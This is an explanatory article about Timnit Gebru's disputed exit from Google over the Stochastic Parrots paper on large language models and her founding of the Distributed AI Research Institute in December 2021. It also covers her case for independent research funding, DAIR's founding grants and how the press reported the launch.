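# The founding of the Distributed AI Research Institute after Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

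## The dispute over a research paper and Gebru's exit from Google, 2018 to 2021

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a small nonprofit that studies how artificial intelligence affects people, often working with the communities concerned. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched it on 2 December 2021, exactly one year after her employment at Google ended. She says Google fired her, while Google has maintained that she resigned. Their dispute began with a research paper on the risks of large language models, the type of software that now runs chatbots. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her team's names from it.

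### Gebru's earlier work and the Ethical AI team

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family and left at 15, when Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, published in Wired, that she came to the United States as a refugee, studied engineering at Stanford and worked on audio circuits at Apple. Her doctoral research was in computer vision. She and her collaborators trained software to recognise cars in Google Street View, found 22 million in images of 200 American cities, and showed that their makes and models correlated with a neighbourhood's racial make-up and crime figures. She later began to wonder whether those crime figures reflected biased policing. In the last chapter of her thesis, she wrote that most work based on data mining, including her own, suffered from algorithmic bias.

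In February 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, then a master's student at MIT, published Gender Shades, a test of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The services of IBM and Microsoft were nearly perfect on white men and far worse on Black women. Error rates for dark-skinned women ran as high as 35%, according to a Bloomberg passage reprinted in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division at the time, and by Simonite's account she got little response there beyond some questions from a product manager. Her main project at Microsoft, Datasheets for Datasets, proposed that AI developers document the contents of their training data the way electronics manufacturers document components. She also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers that grew out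 of an email list. At the field's main conference in 2016 she had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees.

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 as co-leader of the Ethical AI team, which Margaret Mitchell had formed the year before inside Google Brain, the company's best-known AI lab. The team grew to about a dozen people, including social scientists, and had more freedom than other Google groups working on "responsible AI". Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short statements of when an algorithm performs well or badly, and Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to recognizing public figures and to offer it only to vetted media customers, when Microsoft and Amazon were selling theirs with few restrictions.

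Both leaders clashed with management over the treatment of women and Black employees. In 2019 they and two others circulated an internal document stating that senior managers dismissed complaints about inequality as "temper tantrums". One Google researcher, however, told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some people avoided certain technical topics around her because they feared an argument about race and gender. Gebru agreed that one such dispute, on a mailing list in the summer of 2020, had become heated, but she thought it had done some good.

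### The Stochastic Parrots paper

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and uses them to predict and produce language. In 2020 the two best-known examples were Google's BERT, trained on 3.3 billion words, and OpenAI's GPT-3, trained on almost half a trillion. GPT-3 could write fluent sonnets, jokes and computer code. Most people did not see the technology directly, and Fortune (2020) explained it to readers as something that helped to create search engines and digital assistants. It already mattered a good deal to Google, because BERT helped its search engine interpret long queries.

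That September about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of these models, but nobody invited Gebru's team. That month Gebru asked Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethical questions the models raised. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's graduate students. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", surveyed existing research and had 128 references and no new experiments. One academic who saw it after submission described it to Simonite as "middle of the road".

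Bender gave a reporter an early draft of the paper, which MIT Technology Review summarised in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. The draft first discusses energy use, citing a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training one model with an automated search for the best network design would emit 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five average American cars in their lifetimes. A single training run of BERT came to 1,438 pounds, close to one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. The first figure is more than 400 times the second, so how alarming the estimates are depends a lot on which kind of training is typical. The draft also argues that this is unfair, because rich organisations get most of the benefit of large models while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.

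Their next concern was the training data. Text gathered from across the internet contains racist and sexist language, and a model that learns from it will reproduce some of it. The model will also miss newer vocabulary, such as the language of the MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements, and will underrepresent countries where fewer people are online. Nobody can check for all these problems in a collection too large to document, a point that extended Gebru's argument in Datasheets to a much larger scale. They also argued that the money and effort spent on larger models left less for research on smaller, carefully chosen data sets or on systems that might actually understand language.

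The title refers to the last of the paper's concerns. A stochastic parrot strings words together by probability without understanding them, and people who read fluent text tend to assume it has meaning. This makes the models useful for producing misinformation and makes their errors dangerous. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites the case of a Palestinian man whom police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

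By late 2026, language models were proving open conjectures in mathematics and finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day, so the parrot comparison describes them much less well than it described GPT-3. The points about energy and undocumented data do not depend on how capable the models are. Gebru stands by the comparison. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese outlet The Paper, which 东方财富网 (Eastmoney, 2026) republished, she said that chatbots still do not understand what they produce and that nothing added since GPT-3 has changed the underlying mechanism.

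### From internal review to exit

Google employees need the company's approval before submitting a paper for outside publication. Gebru submitted hers for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval the next day, Vice reported. The paper then went to a conference on fairness and technology. By then, Gebru had mentioned it to the communications department and to Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, who replied that it was not his area but that he would "definitely learn from reading it".

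The dispute began on Thursday 19 November. Early that afternoon, a 4:30 meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar, and no one would tell her what it was about. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering to whom Gebru's manager reported, told her to retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. As Gebru recalls it, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, and was vague about why.

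On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, Gebru's manager Samy Bengio read her a document with the objections, which Kacholia had told him not to send. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, it called the paper's treatment of some topics casual and its general picture too bleak, and said Google's own uses of language models were "engineered to avoid" the problems in the paper. It contained no specific edits. Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", and sent it to Kacholia the next day. She told MIT Technology Review that she had hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders". On Monday 30 November, Kacholia replied, asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or taken the names off.

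On Tuesday 1 December, Gebru wrote two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team was stable. She sent the other, which Platformer later published in full, to an internal mailing list called Google Brain Women and Allies. In it, she described the order to retract the paper and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". She also told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge was accountable for the results, and to think about outside pressure instead.

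Kacholia replied on Wednesday 2 December. "We cannot agree to #1 and #2 as you are requesting," she wrote, in the text that Gebru posted and Blavity quoted. She added that Google respected Gebru's decision to leave and was accepting her resignation. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes the rest of the message, which said that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on holiday in Austin, Texas, and learned of the decision from one of her staff, who had written to ask whether she had resigned. Google cut off her corporate account.

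### Fired or resigned

Dean gave the company's version in an email to staff on 3 December. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and had written that without them "she would leave Google and work on an end date". He and Google therefore accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru described her email in almost the same way in a tweet, saying that if Google could not meet the conditions, "then I can work on a last date". Her email was not public when DatacenterDynamics reported on the exit, but this matters less because the two sides largely agree on what it said.

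Dean and Gebru disagree about what this offer meant. Dean treated it as a resignation with the date still open. Gebru described it as the start of a negotiation that she meant to continue after her holiday. Members of her team supported her in an open letter of 7 December, which Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert* quotes at length. They pointed out that Kacholia had bypassed Bengio and written to Gebru's staff. Bengio had not known about the exit in advance, according to alphabetworkers in *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, and said publicly that he was "stunned".

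Kacholia's reply weakens Google's claim that Gebru resigned. If Kacholia had only been accepting a resignation, she would not have needed to bring the date forward or give conduct in a different email as the reason. Gebru had said she would leave under certain conditions at a time to be agreed, but Google chose that same day. Vice added that California law treats a worker as fired if she announces a resignation for a given date and the employer dismisses her at once. That rule does not fit exactly, since Gebru had offered to agree on a date but had not named one. Neither "resigned" nor "fired" fully describes her exit, because on 1 December she raised the possibility of leaving and on 2 December Google made her departure immediate.

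Google was still calling Gebru's departure a resignation when Simonite's article appeared in June 2021, and Gebru still described herself as "fired from Google in 2020" on her social media profile in 2026.

### Whether the paper broke the review rules

Dean's procedural complaint was that Gebru's group had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had then submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. The dates support his claim about the short notice. But he also wrote that "it was approved for submission", so someone with the authority to approve papers had approved this one.

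In its letter of 7 December, the team also wrote that its members had collected data on Google's internal reviews and found that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. These figures come from people who were defending Gebru, and they do not show how many of the late papers dealt with sensitive subjects. But they fit with what Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal who was not on her team, wrote on Twitter. He said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for disclosure of sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". If the figures are even roughly right, Google did not generally enforce the two-week rule, and a breach of it cannot explain why the company ordered a retraction six weeks after approving the paper.

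Gebru also maintained that the company had much more than a day's notice. In her mailing-list email, she wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the idea for the paper before she started writing it, and that in two months they had sent only requests for updates.

### Whether the omissions justified withdrawal

Dean also objected to the paper's content, writing that it "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work on more efficient ones, and bias but not recent methods to reduce it. Information Age quotes a related objection, that describing risks without ways to mitigate them "misses the mark".

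He may have had a point about the energy section, given how far apart the two emission figures were. The draft did mention several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that they were not enough, a judgement a reviewer could fairly dispute. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she had asked for comments from a range of people, including those who build language models and those likely to disagree with her, and still had a document full of their feedback to work through before publication.

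Many AI researchers remarked at the time that missing citations normally lead to a revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. The gaps Dean described may have been real, but specialists still judged the work fit to publish, which makes withdrawal look like a strange remedy. Kacholia's alternative, removing the Google employees' names, looks strange too, because it would have protected the company's name but left the same gaps in the paper. A company may set a higher bar for papers that carry its name, but it is hard to see why Gebru could not have a list of changes when she was asking what to change. If Gebru's notes are accurate, the objections Bengio read to her also had more to do with how bad the paper made the technology look than with its references.

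### Who decided, and why

Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had "ultimately" made the decision on the paper. No one ever established who first asked for its withdrawal or who wrote the anonymous objections. Simonite could not find out, and he could not explain why Gebru's predictable resistance led to her removal within a day. Gebru was also unsure. In December 2020 she said she could not imagine Dean starting it and was surprised that he had signed off on it.

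Gebru and others thought that Google was suppressing criticism of a technology with commercial promise, and one employee with experience of research reviews told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Some suspected a turf war with other responsible-AI groups that had closer ties to product teams. Gebru also pointed to racism and sexism, and her long record of complaints had made her enemies. Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared she would spread their feedback around the company. These motives are compatible, and no public document establishes which ones applied. Gebru may add to her account in her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, which Verso is scheduled to publish on 2 March 2027.

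### The aftermath inside and outside Google

Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the 2018 protests over sexual harassment, immediately started a petition. By the morning of Friday 4 December, nearly 800 Google employees and more than 1,100 people outside the company had signed it, VentureBeat reported. By 15 December, MIT Technology Review counted more than 2,600 signatures from employees and 4,300 from outside. The signatories asked who had taken part in the decision on the paper and called for a firm commitment to research integrity and academic freedom. On 16 December, Alex Hanna, who later joined DAIR, sent the Ethical AI team's own demands to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Fortune (2020), they included an offer for Gebru to return at a higher level and apologies from Dean and Kacholia. Pichai had already written to staff that Google must accept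 responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". In reactions collected by The Next Web, people mocked the phrase for avoiding the word "fired".

The Ethical AI team lost its other leader, Mitchell, less than three months after Gebru's exit. Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in that exit and wrote a script to extract her notes on such incidents from her work email. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, citing "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents. Both sides called her exit a firing, unlike Gebru's, but her lawyers said Google fired her because she had raised concerns about race and gender equity.

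Google also reviewed its handling of Gebru's exit. Afterward, Dean told staff he was sorry that the company had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity". Progress on diversity would now count in top executives' performance reviews, which came close to what Gebru had asked for in her mailing-list email. But Google also tightened its control over research. It put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of all its responsible-AI teams, and projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product staff. Another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had already complained internally that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology, which he likened to "Big Brother stepping in".

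Some employees left in protest, including David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, and the engineer Vinesh Kannan, whose departure AI News (2021) reported. Bengio quit after 14 years and went to Apple. Dean stayed until August 2026, when he left to run a new company, 量子位 (QbitAI, 2026) reported. Outside Google, nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, the fairness conference dropped the company as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Gebru had job offers but did not want to work in the industry again soon. By June 2021 she was raising money for a research institute of her own.

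## Why Gebru wanted an institute outside the technology companies

Gebru had thought about starting an independent research institute before she left Google. She told Quartz in December 2021 that she would have built it slowly, perhaps on the side at first. After her exit, she could not face the same fight at another company, even a small one, and she could imagine no next step except starting the institute.

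Gebru had already formed much of her reasoning when she spoke to MIT Technology Review on 14 December 2020, twelve days after her exit from Google. She accepted that companies might keep employing ethics researchers, but she wanted far more independent research and a wider choice than "DARPA versus corporations" (DARPA is the US military's research agency). By June 2021 she was raising money for an institute that would draw on her experience with the Ethical AI team and Black in AI. It would give researchers an alternative to the two options in the question she put to Simonite: "Do I get paid by the DOD or by Google?"

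In December 2021, the month she launched DAIR, Gebru published an opinion article in the Guardian. According to Quartz, the article described a system in which large technology companies control philanthropy and influence the government's agenda. She concluded that critical research on AI needs independent funding.

### The argument from funding

Gebru believes that whoever pays for research sets its incentives. In Bloomberg's *Timnit Gebru's New Research Group Wants to Free AI*, she said that all funding for AI research served two goals: making a large corporation as much money as possible and killing more people more efficiently. In a 2022 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Big Tech's Big AI Blind Spot*, she traced self-driving cars to DARPA and machine translation to the Cold War. She said that adapting such research to other purposes was like building a tank and then trying to retrofit it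 for something other than war.

Inside a company, these incentives affect which questions researchers ask as well as what they may publish. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that Google had watered down her team's results before the Stochastic Parrots dispute. She complained in The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021) that companies assess harm only once a system is in use, by which time they treat a profitable system as inevitable. She also said they gave little thought to AI that doesn't need huge data sets, or to less profitable aims such as reviving endangered languages.

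Gebru did not think that moving to a university would have solved the problem. Academics and company researchers go to the same conferences and move between the same jobs, and she found the same racism and sexism in both places. According to *Ex-Google researcher*, Brown's report on a talk Gebru gave at the EmTech MIT conference in 2021, she also complained of gatekeeping, harassment and a lack of reward for long-term research. She had similar doubts about philanthropy, because technology billionaires had become important donors.

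Besides separate funding, she called in the same talk for stronger whistleblower protection, anti-discrimination law and labour law. Anti-discrimination law matters because, she argued, people from marginalised groups are often the first to foresee a harm and the most likely to push hard about it. Labour law would let researchers organise, as Google employees did when they protested against a military drone project and the company let the contract lapse. These legal protections would help people who stay at technology companies, so she was not asking every critic to leave.

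### "Distributed", working hours and inevitability

The word "Distributed" came from Gebru's time at Google, where the Ethical AI team had members in New York, Montreal, Johannesburg, Zurich and Accra. She told Quartz that they brought knowledge a team in one place would have lacked. She did not want to uproot people from their communities, because where they live shapes what they know. She also said a distributed organisation is sturdier because it does not depend on one person. WIRED reported that the institute also aimed to recruit in parts of the world where the technology industry rarely hires.

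An exchange at Google illustrates what Gebru thought a company could miss. The Washington Post reported that in 2019 she argued that Google needed more expertise in languages other than English to detect abusive comments online. A vice president replied that the company already had enough expertise on international audiences, although Google Translate did not include Gebru's mother tongue.

Gebru also rejects the ideal of the neutral scientist with a "view from nowhere" and advises researchers to use their own experience. This is slightly at odds with her complaint about company research, because a community harmed by a system also has a stake in the findings. She could answer that an employer can order a researcher to retract a paper, while a community cannot. Still, having researchers in different countries does not guarantee a range of opinions, particularly at an institute whose founder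 has firm views about the industry. Gebru conceded to Quartz that some tunnel vision would always remain.

Gebru also wanted DAIR to have a different working culture. On WNYC she criticised prominent people in technology who boast of working more than 90 hours a week, and said that nobody can do good research on such hours. She told Quartz that she sometimes reminded Raesetje Sefala, DAIR's first research fellow, to enjoy her weekend, and that she did not want the institute to grow for the sake of growth. Shorter hours and a small staff mean less research. That is a reasonable trade-off if the institute studies questions that nobody else is studying, but a serious disadvantage if it competes with larger laboratories on the same questions.

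Gebru's reasons rested on her objection to the belief that AI is "both inevitable and beyond our control", which she stated in DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). If she is right, researchers can propose other things to build as well as document damage. She hoped for systems that would do specific tasks for specific groups of people.

Her claim is easiest to defend for single products. Google limited its face-recognition service, for example, but its competitors did not have to do the same. Changing a whole industry's direction probably takes law or public pressure, and Gebru has asked for both.

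### How much of AI research companies pay for

In her EmTech talk, Gebru cited *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compared technology companies' support for academic research with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched public information for awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. Of these professors, 49 had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. Funding information was available for 33 of them, of whom 19 (58%) had received company money at some point. When the researchers also counted graduate funding and past employment, including internships, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie.

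The 58% leaves out 16 professors who had published too little about their funding. If none of them took company money, the share falls to 39%, and if all of them did, it rises to 71%. The share was also 58% among professors working on any kind of AI, where 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money. The companies were paying for AI research in general, and these numbers are no evidence that they singled out potential critics.

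Abdalla and Abdalla argued that researchers who depend on a funder, or spend a long time around its ideas about ethics, can absorb those ideas without anyone planning it. They did not claim that the companies intended to influence academia, and they did not test whether company money changed what anyone wrote. Their argument is plausible, and they cite evidence of such bias from other fields. But the conference that accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper is a counterexample, since Google had sponsored it in all three years they examined. Fast Company, relying partly on this study, called Big Tech's influence over AI ethics "near total", which went well beyond the data.

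A later, much larger study found a smaller role for companies. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers, public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%, and the rest named no funder. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. Company-funded papers had disproportionate influence, with 12% of them highly cited, compared with 4% of those funded by public bodies or nonprofits.

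The 10% is a minimum, because authors do not always acknowledge their funders and company employees may have no grant to acknowledge. The undercount can be large. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports industry ties for 49% of papers, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Still, the 51% from public bodies and nonprofits is hard to reconcile with Gebru's statement that profit and war account for all AI funding. Some of that money may be military, since public bodies include agencies such as DARPA, but nearly all of it would have to be military for her statement to be literally true.

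Companies have a much firmer hold on the technology itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own, and universities built one. But industry produced only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, while academia produced 68.1%, and the number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Gebru's premise therefore holds for building AI systems but is much weaker for writing papers about them. Outsiders can publish a lot of research, but mostly about systems that companies own and can restrict access to. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code.

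### The case for working inside a company

Critics also have reasons to stay at the companies. Simonite noted that few other institutions could gather the data and computing power to match Google's work, and that jobs in AI ethics outside the large companies were scarcer and much worse paid. In *Can a tiny AI group stand up to Google?*, a Bloomberg column on DAIR's launch, Olson reported one scientist's estimate that salaries at Google's DeepMind laboratory were around $500,000 a year. She thought an institute funded by grants would struggle, though she credited small research groups with exposing bias in algorithms and helping to inform the European Union's AI law.

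Employees can also change a product before it reaches the public, which an outside institute can rarely do. Gebru herself told MIT Technology Review that meaningful ethics work means getting in early, while people are still developing a product. She counters that, even at Google, she changed more by publishing papers that academics, regulators and journalists took up than by raising concerns internally. Her experience is useful evidence for outside pressure, but she wrote those papers as a Google employee with colleagues in the product teams, and the same papers from a small nonprofit might not have had the same effect.

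Google responded to doubts about its in-house research mostly by citing the scale of that work. After Gebru and Mitchell left, the company said that their group was a small part of its responsible AI work, that hundreds of people still worked in the area, and that it would expand those teams. When DAIR launched, a spokesperson pointed WIRED to a report that Google had published more than 500 papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018. Neither number shows whether Google would publish a finding that threatened an important product, which was the point in dispute. According to internal documents that Reuters reported in 2020, and that Abdalla and Abdalla cite, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

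Companies can also choose which data and results to share. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that sharing selectively makes research look unbiased while the company keeps its power over the findings. It recommends that companies not be the only ones to research their own effects.

Some company researchers publish criticism of their industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies based on interviews, surveys and other work with industry practitioners. Five of the nine researchers who wrote it worked at Microsoft Research. The review found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but that practitioners still lacked training and dependable support from their organisations. It does not refute Gebru, since a review of a whole industry is safer for an employer than a paper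 on its main product, but it does count against her remark in the EmTech talk that papers from companies that censor research end up "more like propaganda", at least as a description of company research in general.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that ethics researchers could keep working at companies if they had legal protection and if someone outside the companies had oversight. Without these, she feared they would do what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, covering a problem without changing it.

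### Who can pay for independence

Outside the technology companies, DAIR still needed funding, and it began with grants from large foundations. Gebru saw the risk of relying on funders. "Let's say I antagonize a funder — not these, but others," she told The Washington Post. She told Bloomberg that she also worried about two-year grants running out. Such donors can also be close to the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla, for example, cite a report that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should support.

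Gebru told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that most of DAIR's grants came without restrictions on their use, and that the institute wanted its own revenue so that losing one funder would not matter much. A foundation that does not sell AI has less reason than Google to suppress a paper on language models, but it can still decline to renew a grant, and that loss would quickly affect a small institute.

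For larger sums, Gebru looked to government. She suggested to Quartz that the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, could receive more money for AI, or that a separate national foundation could support critical work from many disciplines. She warned that public money often goes to "the usual suspects". Companies may also influence public funding. Fast Company described a fund for AI ethics research that the National Science Foundation ran jointly with Amazon, which had a good deal to lose from some of the field's recommendations.

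Five years after leaving Google, Gebru had barely changed her position. In *Timnit Gebru*, a June 2026 interview in Scientific American, Satyanarayana (2026) asked her what needed to change in American science. Gebru said that its incentives must be "decoupled from corporations or the military" and that the money had to come from somewhere else, but she did not say where. She was more hopeful about work that needs little money. Her example was Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving languages. It built its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. Such a cluster gives a small organisation control over its own tools, though it would not let outsiders examine the models that the largest companies keep closed.

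## The launch on 2 December 2021 and how the press reported it

DAIR announced its launch on 2 December 2021 in a press release whose headline mentioned the anniversary of Gebru's "ouster from Google". DAIR described itself as an independent institute that would "counter Big Tech's pervasive influence" on AI. It said researchers around the world would set their own agenda and work in their own communities. About half of the release is praise from the heads of four organisations funding the institute.

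The release gave no budget, staff numbers or advisers. *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*, an announcement from DAIR's fiscal sponsor, Code for Science and Society, gave some of these details. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that receives and administers money for a project without its own legal status. Code for Science and Society, founded in 2016 and based in Portland, Oregon, sponsors a range of data and technology projects. The announcement introduced Gebru as founder and executive director and named two advisers: Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about racism in search engines, and the Kenyan researcher Ciira wa Maina, who helped to start a workshop called Data Science Africa.

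The sponsor also wrote that DAIR would foster AI systems "created by and for Black people in the US and Africa", while DAIR's own release referred more generally to communities across the globe.

Gebru described her plans in interviews. She told Bloomberg that she intended to hire five researchers over the next year, in addition to Raesetje Sefala, the research fellow already working in South Africa. She wanted to study social media companies in regions where she thought they did too little about dangerous content, such as Ethiopia, which was then at war. She also hoped to advise other organisations on AI and to set up a fellowship for people affected by it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) cited a Reuters report that her plans also included AI-based solutions to food insecurity and climate change, and teaching activists and lawmakers.

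That is a very long list for seven people, but Gebru did not seem to expect quick results. She told NBC News, in an interview quoted in The Root's *Timnit Gebru and Other Black Women Researchers*, that DAIR could not live up to its values "without slowing down" and putting more resources into each project.

### The founding grants

Most outlets reported that DAIR started with $3.7 million. SiliconANGLE said the money came from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, which works on racial equity in technology. *Corporate Ethics Counterbalance*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, put the total at $3 million and left out Rockefeller. DAIR and its sponsor also named only four funders, while Bloomberg and Quartz named all five.

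The MacArthur and Ford foundations' records list their grants to DAIR under its sponsor, Code for Science and Society, because DAIR could not yet receive money itself. MacArthur's page *Code for Science and Society* lists $1 million for DAIR over two years, awarded in 2021. Ford approved another $1 million in October 2021, for a period ending in March 2024. Both grants were for DAIR's general operations, so Gebru could spend them on salaries as well as on particular studies.

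Rockefeller's contribution was much smaller. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced "nearly $200,000" for DAIR on 28 March 2022, almost four months after the launch. But the foundation lists a grant for DAIR under 2021, towards the cost of developing "a new AI research center", so Bloomberg was probably right to include Rockefeller. DAIR may have left Rockefeller out of its release because the foundation had not yet announced the grant.

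These three grants total about $2.2 million. If the $3.7 million came only from the five reported funders, Open Society and the Kapor Center together gave about $1.5 million. InfluenceWatch's *Code for Science and Society*, a profile on a conservative site that tracks nonprofits, lists $1.25 million in Open Society grants to the sponsor since 2021, but does not state how much went to DAIR. Its amounts are also doubtful, since it lists a 2023 MacArthur grant to DAIR of $1.25 million, nearly three times the $450,000 that MacArthur records for that year.

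The Batch may have given a lower total because it rounded down or used an earlier figure. Its omission of Rockefeller does not explain the difference, since subtracting that grant from $3.7 million still leaves about $3.5 million. The $3.7 million figure is consistent with the records, although they confirm only about three-fifths of it.

This was a lot of money for a new nonprofit, equal to nearly two-thirds of the $5.8 million that InfluenceWatch gives as the sponsor's total revenue in the financial year ending in mid-2021. It was very little by the companies' standards, enough to pay seven DeepMind scientists for one year at the salary of about $500,000 that Olson reported.

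### Short grants, slow growth and consulting

The terms of the MacArthur and Ford grants help explain Gebru's worry about two-year funding, which she thought she could lose if she kept criticising powerful people in technology. She also told Bloomberg that she wanted to avoid funders who had questionable ethics or would try to sway her researchers, which limited her options for replacement funding.

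Gebru planned to "grow very slowly and conservatively". A small payroll makes it easier to turn down a donor. In a Guardian article quoted in Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group*, she wrote that antagonising a funder would risk her colleagues' jobs as well as her own. Even so, five hires would have taken DAIR from two people to seven in a year, which is not obviously slow. Spread over two years, $3.7 million comes to roughly $260,000 a year for each of seven people, before computing, travel and other costs. DAIR could afford the hires for that period but would need new funding to keep them longer.

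The two largest known funders renewed their support. In August 2023, seven months before its first grant ended, the Ford Foundation approved a second grant of $1.1 million, which ran from October 2023 to September 2025. MacArthur gave $450,000 in 2023, which covered only 11 months at about the same annual rate as before. Gebru had feared losing her funders. That did not happen in the first round of renewals, but she did not get the longer commitments she wanted.

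She also planned for DAIR to earn money from consulting, as WIRED first reported. Tech Brew presented this as a way to "cement its independence". Whether it would depends on the clients, and neither Tech Brew nor SiliconANGLE named any. The companies with the largest budgets for advice on AI ethics include the ones DAIR was set up to criticise, and a consultant can lose a client by being too blunt, just as a nonprofit can lose a donor. Many small contracts with nonprofits or public bodies would reduce this risk, but probably bring in less money.

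### The first days of coverage

Many reports adopted Gebru's account of her exit, that Google had fired her. The Washington Post used "fired" in its headline. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) also stated the firing as fact and did not mention that Google disputed it. The Hindu opened in the same way. Bloomberg wrote "dismissed" but later gave both accounts in a single sentence. SiliconANGLE did much the same with "terminated" and added Pichai's apology to staff. Silicon Republic was more careful, writing that Gebru "said she was fired". Silicon UK's *Former Google Scientist Timnit Gebru Founds AI Institute* called it a "controversial exit" and gave a fuller version of Google's side.

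"Fired" is defensible shorthand, but an article that uses the word without Google's account leaves readers unaware of the dispute.

The outlets also emphasised different parts of the story. Bloomberg concentrated on Gebru's attempt to do research without corporate or military money, and on the difficulty of funding it. TNW, which took its quotations from a summit held by Women in AI Ethics, presented the launch as a challenge to the companies' control over research. Tech Brew gave more attention to the consulting plan. In its reply to WIRED, Google discussed its own research output but did not address DAIR's prospects.

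Several of the articles relied on other outlets' reporting or on the press release. SiliconANGLE drew on WIRED and Reuters, and Silicon UK on Reuters. TheGrio's *Ex-Google AI ethics expert Timnit Gebru to launch anti-bias research institute* (2021) and Black Enterprise's *Google Fired A Black Leading AI Scientist* both relied on The Washington Post, while The Hindu and Silicon Republic quoted the press release. Several of these outlets repeat the $3.7 million figure, but their articles are not separate confirmations of it.

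Some reports contain mistakes. Black Enterprise and Essence called DAIR a "firm", and Tech Brew called its funders "investors", although foundations get no share of a nonprofit in return for a grant. Black Enterprise and Essence also wrote that Google let Gebru go after she had published papers critical of its work, but there was only one paper, and it had not yet been published. The Batch reported that she had refused to "retract or alter" the paper, although Google had never given her any edits to make.

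### The longer articles

Quartz published an interview with Gebru later in December. The article used the word "fired" and included a note that Google had declined to comment directly on her departure. Most of the interview was about how she wanted to run DAIR. The interviewer pressed her on one possible weakness, asking how she would guard against tunnel vision.

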